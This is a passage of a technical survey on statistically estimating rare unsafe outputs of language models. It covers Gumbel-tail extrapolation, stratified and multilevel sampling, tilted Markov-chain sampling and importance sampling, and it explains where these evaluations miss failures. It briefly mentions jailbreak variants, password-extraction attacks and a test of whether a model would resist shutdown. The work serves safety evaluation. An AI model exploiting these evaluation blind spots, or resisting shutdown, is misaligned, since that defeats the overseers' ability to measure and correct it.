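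Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, avoid this by setting the maximum number of outputs for each prompt before seeing any of them. They record how many outputs it takes to get an unsafe one. If none appears before the limit, they know only that it would have taken longer, as when a medical trial ends while a patient is still alive. From these records they calculate a number of outputs that a new prompt should produce before failing. The method can aim for this number to be right for about 90% of new prompts from the same source, even if one output affects the next. The other 10% may fail sooner, and could include the prompts that an attacker would most like to find.

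## Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts to deployment scale

Sampling the same prompts thousands of times uncovers failures on those prompts, but a deployed model will also receive prompts riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how risky the worst of these will be. If 1,000 test prompts all pass, their results are identical, but their failure probabilities might range from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The spacing of the highest probabilities may give some idea of how risky the worst prompt in a million would be.

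### The Gumbel-tail method

Suppose a tester has $m$ prompts and wants to estimate the worst-prompt risk among $n$ future prompts from the same distribution, where $n$ is much larger than $m$. Jones and colleagues use the following procedure, which they call the Gumbel-tail method (all logarithms are natural).

1. Estimate the failure probability $p_i$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, one in a thousand gives −1.93, and one half gives 0.37. As $p_i$ approaches 1, the score grows without limit.
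3. Take the ten highest scores. Let $S(\psi)$, the survival function, be the share of all prompts that score above $\psi$. For the $i$-th highest score, estimate it as $i/(m+1)$, and fit a straight line by least squares:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

4. Find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Its survival is $1/n$, so $\log(1/n)=a\psi+b$, which gives

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi(n)}\right)$$

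The forecast is $p(n)$, and the slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. The formula printed in the paper has $-b$, but the line before it implies $+b$.

Take an invented test of 999 prompts whose ten highest scores are −1.90, −2.10, −2.14, −2.20, −2.27, −2.29, −2.31, −2.35, −2.38 and −2.40. The riskiest prompt fails about once in 800 outputs and the tenth about once in 61,000. One output to each of the ten would show a failure only about 0.2% of the time, so an ordinary test would almost certainly come back clean. The fitted line has $a=-4.75$ and $b=-16.01$, and the forecasts are:

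| Number of prompts | Forecast score | Forecast worst-prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.92 | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | −1.43 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | −0.95 | 7.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.46 | 20% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.99 | 69% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts $n$ multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, here 0.62, so $-\log p$ follows a power law in $n$.

The line also predicts aggregate risk. Averaging $p$ over the fitted tail gives a failure rate of about 9 in a million. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a million prompts would be above 99.9%, even though the worst single prompt fails only a fifth of the time.

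These forecasts are based on ten numbers and depend heavily on the highest. If the riskiest prompt had failed once in 240 outputs instead of once in 800, the forecast for a million prompts would rise from 20% to 46%. If it had failed once in 3,500, the forecast would fall to 9%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

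### Why the tail might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, which does for the largest of many random values roughly what the central limit theorem does for their average. Suppose we take the maximum of $n$ independent draws from a distribution and rescale it suitably as $n$ grows. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges, the limit is one of three types. Heavy tails, such as those that fall off as a power of the value, lead to a Fréchet distribution. Values with a hard upper bound usually lead to a Weibull distribution. Tails that fall off roughly exponentially lead to a Gumbel distribution, which lies between the other two.

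The Gumbel distribution has the cumulative form $\exp(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta})$. Far out in the tail $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$ is tiny, and since $1-e^{-\epsilon}\approx\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$,

$$\log S(\psi)\approx-\frac{\psi-\mu}{\beta}$$

This is a straight line with slope $a=-1/\beta$ and intercept $b=\mu/\beta$.

The theorem doesn't imply that a language model's scores are of the Gumbel type, so Jones and colleagues argue for this by analogy with training. A model's loss, which is the negative log of the probability it gives to the right text, falls roughly as a power of the computation used in training. Drawing more prompts and keeping the riskiest is also a crude kind of optimisation, so $-\log p$ for the riskiest prompt might fall as a power of $n$. This makes the straight line plausible, but only measurements can show whether a given model has one.

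Even when a tail is of the Gumbel type, its log survival curve may bend, as the bell curve's does. A line tangent to the bell curve's log survival at the one-in-1,000 point would put the one-in-a-million point at 5.1 standard deviations, which only one draw in seven million exceeds. The true value is 4.75. The theory supports extrapolating by a fixed factor from larger and larger samples, but gives much less support for extrapolating further and further from the same sample, which is what a tester with a fixed budget wants to do.

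*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how hard it is to check the shape of the tail from the data. The usual summary of the shape is a number called the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. For a near-exponential tail, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of values in the tail. With ten values the standard error is about 0.32, so ten values can hardly distinguish the three types.

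In a pilot of 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added noise to a small model's inputs, and the tail index of its toxicity scores seemed to rise by 0.28. The pilot's fit passed a standard test, but with 30,000 prompts per condition the difference was 0.009.

Zhou also found that the scale of the score affects the result. On toxicity scores between 0 and 1, four models appeared to have very heavy tails, with indices of 0.9 to 1.2. After a transformation that removed the upper limit at 1, the indices in the top 1% of scores were between −0.18 and 0. The double logarithm in the Gumbel-tail method removes the same limit, which is a good reason to use it. However, Zhou scored single outputs and did not test per-prompt failure probabilities.

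### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their method, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. For each of the 19, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The team split these at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic made them.

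Most of these experiments used one of two proxies for the probability of a harmful answer. One was the probability that the model would give a particular sentence, such as a one-line recipe for chlorine gas. The other was the probability of a key ingredient's name once the model had begun that sentence. A developer can compute either from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, even if the value is far too small to find by sampling. But a model can give the same recipe in thousands of other wordings, so both proxies can be far from the per-prompt failure probability.

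The comparison method was a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from their mean and standard deviation. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety forecast but hardly matters when the true probability is $10^{-20}$, and many of the probabilities were astronomically small. The forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

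The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-prompt risk 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.1 for the log-normal method, which depends mainly on typical queries.

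A smaller experiment came closer to real failures. The team sampled 100 to 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted any output containing the key term as harmful. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the evaluation set was off by a factor of 3. This is encouraging, although a warning that mentions the key term would count as harmful, and the largest deployment set had only 10,000 queries. The method also needs many outputs per prompt. Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from per-prompt estimates that need fewer samples.

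The method also did well on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set an assistant's role) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of the unwanted choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no probability in the evaluation set exceeded 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful. In those cases the errors were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the baseline.

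A red team could also use the forecasts to decide how to spend its budget. Given a choice between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one, the method picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Its accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same generator, and the deployment sets were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets. The aggregate-risk tests reached 500,000 queries only by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000, so they contained no new kinds of query. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but each tenfold increase in queries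 is another chance to encounter a kind of prompt that is missing from all the data.

### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the forecast goes wrong. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others, they split the error in the highest deployment score into

$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

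where $T$ is the rank term, $C$ the curvature term and $G$ the occupancy term.

The rank term exists even if the tail is straight, because the tester doesn't know how rare each test prompt is. The method treats the riskiest of $m$ prompts as a one-in-$(m+1)$ prompt, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, its rarity is closer to one in $1.8m$. Because the method treats the prompt as less rare than it typically is, the forecast rises too fast. With ten points, the rank term is positive on average, so it tends to cause overprediction. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, who underestimated only a third of the time and noticed that their overestimates grew the further they extrapolated.

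A forecast from 44 test prompts is very noisy even when every assumption holds. For 891 deployment prompts and a straight tail, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that the average bias is equivalent to forecasting for a deployment 2.7 times larger. Other estimates of the ranks can remove this bias, but most of the scatter remains. Schwarzer and Niekum's figures imply that one standard deviation of the error is equivalent to changing the deployment size by a factor of about 20.

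Curvature makes the forecast too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts get rarer, as with the bell curve, and too low if the tail is heavier than exponential.

The occupancy term is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low. It appears when deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the evaluation set happens to lack. All ten points on the line then come from ordinary prompts, even though the worst prompt in deployment is of the rare kind.

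Schwarzer and Niekum built a simple example with an agent that has to cross a small grid to reach a goal. The score is the reward that the agent loses by not acting optimally. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. An evaluation set of 96 layouts contains

$$96\times0.00154\approx0.15$$

trap-filled layouts on average, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about three. If the layouts are independent draws, the evaluation set has an 86% chance of containing none, and the deployment set has a 95% chance of containing at least one. In about 82% of cases, then, the line describes only trap-free layouts and the worst case in deployment is a grid full of traps.

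The same thing could happen to the invented test above. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a separate family on which the model always fails. A test of 999 prompts would miss the family 99% of the time, and the tester would then get the same ten scores and the same forecast of 20% for a million prompts. But a million prompts would include about ten from the family, so the true worst-prompt risk would be 100%. This is the spike that ruined the Monte Carlo estimate, and measuring the failure probability of every test prompt exactly would not reveal it.

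### Tails in real conversations

Large underpredictions also occur on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat conversations labeled toxic in the dataset, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was about 0.05%, but the actual value was 3.2%, an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude after extrapolating by only a factor of eight.

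Other scores gave different errors. Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated five scores from 5,000 prompts to 50,000, using WildChat conversations and a small Qwen model. On average, the forecasts were too high for reply length, a toxicity classifier's score, the probability of harmful words and the reply's improbability per token. They were too low on average for the improbability of the whole reply, with a very wide spread. Enlarging the evaluation set from 1,000 to 25,000 prompts while keeping the tenfold ratio did not remove the excess error on most of these scores.

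A tester therefore can't apply a correction that worked for one kind of harm to another. Even for offensive or harmful words, the error went in opposite directions on toxic prompts and in the broader WildChat test, which used a somewhat different score.

### Training a model to fit the forecast

If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting formula that uses only common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of scored prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast results on the second, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

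A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability on new cases rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of the training signal that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

They tested this on a password game, in which the model's instructions contain a secret word and each prompt tries to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts contained text optimised by an automated attack, so evaluation sets usually had none of these prompts and deployment sets usually had some. On passwords not used in training, their training method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Directly training the model to keep the secret reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the forecast afterwards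 without changing the model. Both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

In the grid, the advantage over ordinary training was smaller. The error fell by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for training the agent to collect more reward. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Schwarzer and Niekum offer a gentler version for developers who want to leave the model almost unchanged. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, and it improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. Their first attempts on those prompts used the stronger version, which ruined the models' replies.

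The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The language-model scores covered only the first token of the reply, so a model might learn to start politely and leak the password later. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none, so it had not learned to delay the leak.

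A more basic limitation is that training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt. The 20 training sets for the grid contained about 60 trap-filled layouts in total, and the password game's training prompts included the optimised attacks. The method can teach a model to behave predictably on a rare kind of prompt that the developer already has, which improves the forecast for new evaluation sets that happen to lack it. It offers no assurance about a kind that is also missing from the training data.

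### Checking a forecast before relying on it

A tester with 1,000 scored prompts can first test the forecast on a smaller scale by fitting the line to a random 100 and comparing its prediction with the worst score among the other 900. Repeating this over many random splits will show how noisy the forecast is and whether it tends to be too high or too low over that ninefold range. Refitting with the top 20 or 50 scores may reveal a bend in the tail.

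If the forecasts pass these checks, extrapolation can estimate things about rare failures that a clean pass-or-fail test can't, such as how bad the worst of 100,000 variations on a known jailbreak might be. This works when the rarer prompts continue the tail already visible in the tester's sample. The checks can't detect a separate rare region that all 1,000 prompts missed, so the forecast is not an upper limit on worst-prompt risk.

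## Adapting the sample by strata and by stages

A tester who suspects that failures cluster in certain kinds of prompt can divide the prompts into groups and sample some groups more heavily. The tester can also approach a rare failure in stages, starting from the outcomes that came closest to it. Either method can require far fewer samples than purely random sampling, but both use early results to decide where to sample next, so they may never sample a region that the early samples missed.

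### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the prompt distribution into groups called strata, for example by topic, language or format, and samples each one separately. Let $W_h$ be the share of prompts in stratum $h$, $F_h$ its failure rate and $n_h$ the number of prompts drawn from it. The estimate is the average of the observed failure rates, weighted by $W_h$. With one output per prompt, its variance is

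$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h},\qquad \sigma_h=\sqrt{F_h(1-F_h)}$$

For a fixed total number of prompts, this is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sigma_h$, the stratum's size times its standard deviation.

Suppose 10% of prompts are medical, and the model fails on 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 1.45%. A plain random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about 1,000 medical ones and have a standard error of 0.120 percentage points. The best allocation draws about 3,200 medical prompts and 6,800 others, which reduces the standard error to 0.093 points. Plain sampling would need about 16,400 prompts to match that.

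Stratification helps more when someone can name a rare group in advance. In the earlier example of a model that fails on every Welsh prompt, a test with a Welsh stratum would find the failure on the first Welsh prompt.

Some numerical integration programs choose the strata automatically. MISER uses a fraction of its points to estimate how much the function varies, then halves the region along whichever axis gives the smallest combined variance. It divides the remaining points between the halves in proportion to their standard deviations, then repeats this inside each half. VEGAS makes several passes over the whole region. Each pass builds a histogram of the function along every axis, and the next pass draws more points where the histograms are high and reweights them to correct for the uneven sampling.

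VEGAS is practical in many dimensions because it keeps a separate histogram for each axis. With ten axes and 50 bins per axis, it needs 500 bins, while a full grid would need about $10^{17}$. But separate histograms can't represent how the axes combine. If a function has peaks at two opposite corners of a square, VEGAS concentrates its points at all four corners, so about half of them land near the two corners without peaks.

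Neither program solves the narrow-spike problem, because if the early points all miss the spike, their results won't lead the program to send more points there. Prompts don't have axes, so a red team would have to split them by labels such as topic and language.

### When the pilot finds nothing

The best allocation depends on the failure rates, which the tester doesn't know. The usual solution is a pilot. Suppose the tester in the medical example starts with 100 prompts from each stratum. The chance that the 100 non-medical prompts all pass is

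$$0.995^{100}\approx 0.61$$

If they do, the estimated standard deviation of that stratum is zero, so the formula gives it no more samples and all 9,800 remaining prompts are medical.

| Design | Medical prompts | Other prompts | Typical estimate | Typical reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.45% | 0.120 points |
| Best allocation | 3,200 | 6,800 | 1.45% | 0.093 points |
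| Pilot found no other failures | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% | 0.030 points |
| Same pilot, half the budget reserved | 5,500 | 4,500 | 1.45% | 0.103 points |

The misled design has the smallest standard error, but its estimate is 15 standard errors too low. A larger sample would only add more medical prompts.

The tester can fix this by guaranteeing every stratum a minimum number of samples, whatever the pilot shows. In the last row of the table, the tester reserves half the budget for sampling the strata in proportion to their size. The 4,500 non-medical prompts will then contain about 22 failures, so the tester will almost certainly notice them. The standard error is about 10% larger than under the best allocation, so the tester would need 21% more prompts to match that allocation's precision.

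Setting a minimum sample for each stratum takes many prompts when there are many strata. Twenty topics, ten languages and five formats make 1,000 combinations, so 300 prompts for each would take 300,000 prompts. A clean result in one stratum would still only bound its failure rate at about 1%. A stratum with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce no failures in 300 prompts 97% of the time.

If no stratum produces a failure, a valid 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate is about

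$$3\,\max_h\frac{W_h}{n_h}$$

because all the remaining risk could be in the stratum with the fewest samples for its size. Sampling in proportion to size gives the familiar $3/n$, and no other allocation gives a lower limit. With 9,900 medical prompts and 100 others, a completely clean test would support a limit of only 2.7%, compared with 0.03% for proportional sampling. Stratifying is useful for finding failures and for measuring common ones, but it doesn't strengthen a clean result.

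### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It requires a score that ranks outcomes by how close they are to failure.

1. Draw $N$ outcomes at random and score them.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% pass, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are $N$ again. Make a series of random changes to each copy, and undo any change that takes it below the threshold.
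4. Raise the threshold so that 10% of the new set pass, and repeat until the threshold reaches the score that counts as failure.

If $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ are the thresholds and $L_K$ marks failure, then

$$\Pr[s\ge L_K]=\Pr[s\ge L_1]\times\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}]$$

and each stage estimates one factor.

The changes in step 3 have to preserve the original distribution among outcomes above the threshold. Testers usually ensure this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts or rejects each change with a probability based partly on how likely the old and new versions are under the original distribution. Testers can calculate those likelihoods if a language model wrote the test prompts, but nobody can calculate them for prompts taken from user traffic.

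Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, so that splitting reaches it in six stages with a factor of 0.1 each. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the relative variance of each factor is

$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times 1{,}000}=0.009$$

The squared relative errors of the six stages add up to 0.054, so the overall relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need $1/(10^{-6}\times 0.054)$, or about 18.5 million samples, for the same precision, while splitting appears to need 6,000.

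The actual saving is smaller, because the copies start out identical and become roughly independent only after many changes. If each copy needs 1,000 changes, the five rounds of copying require five million evaluations, and the saving falls from 3,000-fold to less than fourfold. The saving is larger for rarer failures: with the same settings, a one-in-a-billion failure takes eight million evaluations with splitting and about 12 billion with plain sampling.

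The version that chooses its thresholds as it runs is called subset simulation or adaptive multilevel splitting (*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, 2014). The basic idea goes back to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to estimate what share of small random changes to an input would make a neural network give the wrong answer. For an image classifier, their score was the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the original label. Once the score reaches zero, the classifier has changed its answer.

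They first checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had listed 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and exact methods had shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples. It took about three minutes per property, while a typical splitting run took three seconds. Both methods correctly found no violations of the other 328 properties.

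On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the splitting estimates closely matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. For rarer failures, Webb and colleagues could only check that the estimate stabilized as they made more changes to each copy.

The algorithm would run forever on a network that never fails, so they stop it and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A reported zero does not prove that no failure exists. They also warn that the method may be the wrong choice against a capable adversary, who could find failures too rare for the method to detect.

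Splitting works well for image classifiers because their score changes gradually as the pixels change, and can therefore be used to identify which images are getting closer to failure. In red-teaming, however, the judge often gives only a yes or a no, and a single word can turn a refusal into compliance.

### Sampling a tilted distribution

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual tilt towards high scores. They studied TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, and had it continue one story opening for 100 tokens. They asked, among other things, how often it would write something far too difficult for a child. They scored difficulty with the automated readability index, which uses the length of words and sentences and runs from about 1 for text suited to a five-year-old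 to 14 for text suited to a university student.

If $p(y)$ is the model's probability of writing story $y$ and $\phi(y)$ is the story's score, the tilted distribution is

$$p_b(y)\propto e^{b\,\phi(y)}\,p(y)$$

Each extra point on the difficulty scale multiplies a story's relative probability by $e^b$, so a positive $b$ makes difficult stories more common and a negative $b$ favours easy ones.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so they used a Markov chain, in which each story is a modified version of the one before. The algorithm cuts the current story at a random token and has the model write a new ending. When $b$ is positive, it always accepts a new version that scores higher, and accepts one that scores $d$ points lower with probability $e^{-bd}$. With $b=1$, it accepts a version that scores one point lower 37% of the time. If it rejects the new version, it keeps the old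 one. After enough steps, the stories follow the tilted distribution, and the tester can reweight them to recover their probabilities under the original model.

Dorman and colleagues used ten strengths of tilt in each direction and added 200,000 ordinary samples. They generated about eight million stories in all, but a typical step rewrote only half a story, so this took about as many tokens as four million ordinary stories. For comparison, they drew four million ordinary samples. The highest readability scores among these were close to the highest in the training data, while the tilted samples scored well beyond that. The conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* gives an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion for the rarest stories generated.

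Some of the "difficult" stories were nonsense. One repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the readability formula treats as a very long word. The model still gave such text a fairly high probability, which is useful to know about the model. The example also shows that a sampler strongly biased toward high scores will find whatever raises the score.

In their error analysis, Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each chain and every tilt strength at which parallel chains disagreed too much. They then calculated 96% intervals by resampling whole chains, and checked how far the estimates moved when they doubled the number of steps. Some estimates in the far tails changed by nearly their full size, so they consider these likely to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

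These checks all compare the chains with one another, so they can't reveal a group of stories that every chain missed. The ordinary samples provide an independent check, but four million of them give little information about probabilities below one in a million.

Red-teaming adds another difficulty when the score is a judge's verdict of 0 or 1. Every harmless output scores 0, so the algorithm accepts every harmless rewrite. Until the chain happens to reach a failure, its search is no more directed than plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues recognise this and recommend a smoother score that rises as the output approaches the behaviour of interest.

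Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested the sampler on events whose true probabilities they could calculate, each being the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. The sampler was accurate for moderately common tokens but recorded no hits on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the sampler's local changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of outputs.

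Yang and colleagues compared the sampler with their own method, which retrains the model to produce the event more often, and gave the sampler 1.38 times as much computation. That was probably still a small amount. In other experiments in the paper, one estimate by their method took about as much computation as 68,000 plain outputs of ten tokens. If the comparison was on a similar scale, the sampler had the equivalent of about 94,000 outputs, and plain sampling with that many would also rarely hit an event with a probability below 1 in 100,000. The result is good evidence that the sampler had little or no advantage on these events with that much computation, but it doesn't show that a run of eight million stories would fail too.

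### Splitting partial outputs

Splitting can also work on unfinished outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at regular intervals, group similar partial outputs into bins, and give each occupied bin about the same number of copies. Each copy carries a share of its bin's probability.

For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 partial stories look calm and ten look tense. After the reallocation there are 500 of each, and every tense copy has weight $0.01/500=0.00002$. If 50 of the tense stories and none of the calm ones end up toxic, the estimated probability is $50\times 0.00002=0.001$.

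The method has a built-in minimum allocation because it keeps at least one copy in every occupied bin. Its estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but a poor choice can make the estimate from a single run very inaccurate.

In one test, the probability of a toxic story was estimated at 1.24 in 100,000 from a million plain samples. When Liu and colleagues formed the bins using only the toxicity score, 97% of the final stories were toxic, but the estimates varied so much that plain sampling was about 2.6 times as efficient. The final stories probably descended from only a few early versions. The opening of a story that ends up toxic may also show little sign of toxicity, so the score is a poor guide early on.

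Binning the early text by the model's internal activations and the later text by the toxicity score improved the results. The best of these versions was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Even so, with 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation of its estimates was about 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated.

They also tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The reported failure probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that plain sampling can also measure them.

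A tester can rescore the finished outputs if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, the true probability of failure for one prompt rose from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The versions that used internal activations gave average estimates within about 2% of the new value without generating more outputs.

### When the score leads away from failures

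These staged methods all assume that outcomes with better scores are on the way to the failures that matter. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed simple engineering examples where this assumption is false.

In one, a system depends on two independent quantities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which both follow a standard bell curve. It fails if $u_1$ exceeds 4 or $u_2$ exceeds 5. The first failure has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000 and is 110 times as likely as the second. The score is a safety margin, so lower values are closer to failure. It is the smaller of

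$$g_1=\begin{cases}0.85-0.1u_1 & u_1\le 3.5\\ 4-u_1 & u_1>3.5\end{cases}\qquad g_2=\begin{cases}2.3-u_2 & u_2\le 2\\ 0.5-0.1u_2 & u_2>2\end{cases}$$

As $u_2$ rises from zero, the margin shrinks quickly at first and slowly later, while the reverse is true for $u_1$. By the second threshold, which the most dangerous 1% of outcomes pass, about 99% of the survivors have a high $u_2$, and only about 1% are heading for the likelier failure. With 500 samples per stage, as in Breitung's runs, there are 50 survivors, so on average only half a sample is heading for that failure. Most runs will therefore have no such samples left, follow $u_2$ to 5, and give an estimate near 3 in 10 million, which is about 110 times too low.

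If the score were the distance to the nearer limit, the smaller of $4-u_1$ and $5-u_2$, the same algorithm would follow $u_1$ and get roughly the right answer. The same inputs count as failures under both scores.

Another of Breitung's examples has four failure regions of equal size and shape. Of 50 runs, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung suggests that missing regions could cause a systematic underestimate, but the effect should be small here because the regions are symmetrical and the same share of samples passes each threshold in all of them. A red team that used such a run to list a model's weaknesses would still usually leave out at least one. If the regions differed, as in the first example, the estimated probability could also be badly wrong.

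The user gets no warning of either problem. Breitung also ran subset simulation 500 times on a standard example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, so the textbook interval is misleading. An interval calculated from the logarithms of the estimates would be more suitable.

These difficulties are well known in engineering. The documentation for OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* software routine warns that counterexamples exist. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) call failure regions with several dominant parts a prominent challenge. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes a modified algorithm for runs that get stuck in one part of the space.

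Language models could easily have the same problem. Suppose a red team scores replies by how much help they give with a dangerous request, then keeps rewording the English prompts that score highest. The scores may rise steadily as the model gives away more detail. If the model also complies fully with any request in Welsh, small changes to an English prompt won't lead the search to Welsh, because a half-translated prompt may score no better than the original. More samples per stage would mostly produce more English prompts.

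A tester can reduce this risk by running the staged search separately in each stratum, giving each one its own starting prompts and a guaranteed share of the budget. Repeating the search with a different score is also worthwhile, since a failure that the search moves away from under one score may be easy to reach under another.

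## Importance sampling of a model's outputs

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model that fails often, called the proposal. To correct for the difference between the two models, the tester weights each output by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. Unlike splitting and tilting, this method doesn't need a score that rises as an output gets closer to failure.

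### The estimator

Take a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model under test gives output $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. With $J(y)$ as the judge's verdict, the per-prompt failure probability is

$$\mu=\sum_y p(y)\,J(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,J(y)$$

The right-hand sum is an average over the proposal's outputs, so $N$ samples from the proposal give the estimate

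$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(y_i)\,J(y_i),\qquad w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $w(y)$ is the importance weight.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and a proposal makes every failing output 5,000 times more likely, so half of its samples are failures. Each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. A thousand samples will contain about 500 failures, which gives an estimate of $500\times0.0002/1{,}000=0.0001$, with a standard error of about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need ten million outputs to match that precision.

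An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences between the models compound. If the proposal makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is $1.05^{-200}$, or about 1/17,000.

The estimate is unbiased if $q(y)>0$ for every failing output the model can give, which is called the support condition. This is usually easy to meet because language models give nearly every token some probability, but a proposal can violate it if its sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. Meeting the condition does not make a run of 1,000 samples reliable, because even $q(y)=10^{-30}$ satisfies it.

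The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to failures:

$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,J(y)}{\mu}$$

Every sample from $q^*$ would be a failure with a weight of exactly $\mu$, so one sample would give the right answer. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $\mu$, the quantity being estimated, and collecting such samples by waiting for the model to fail is slow because failures are rare. In practice, testers look for a proposal that resembles $q^*$.

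### Steering the model toward failure

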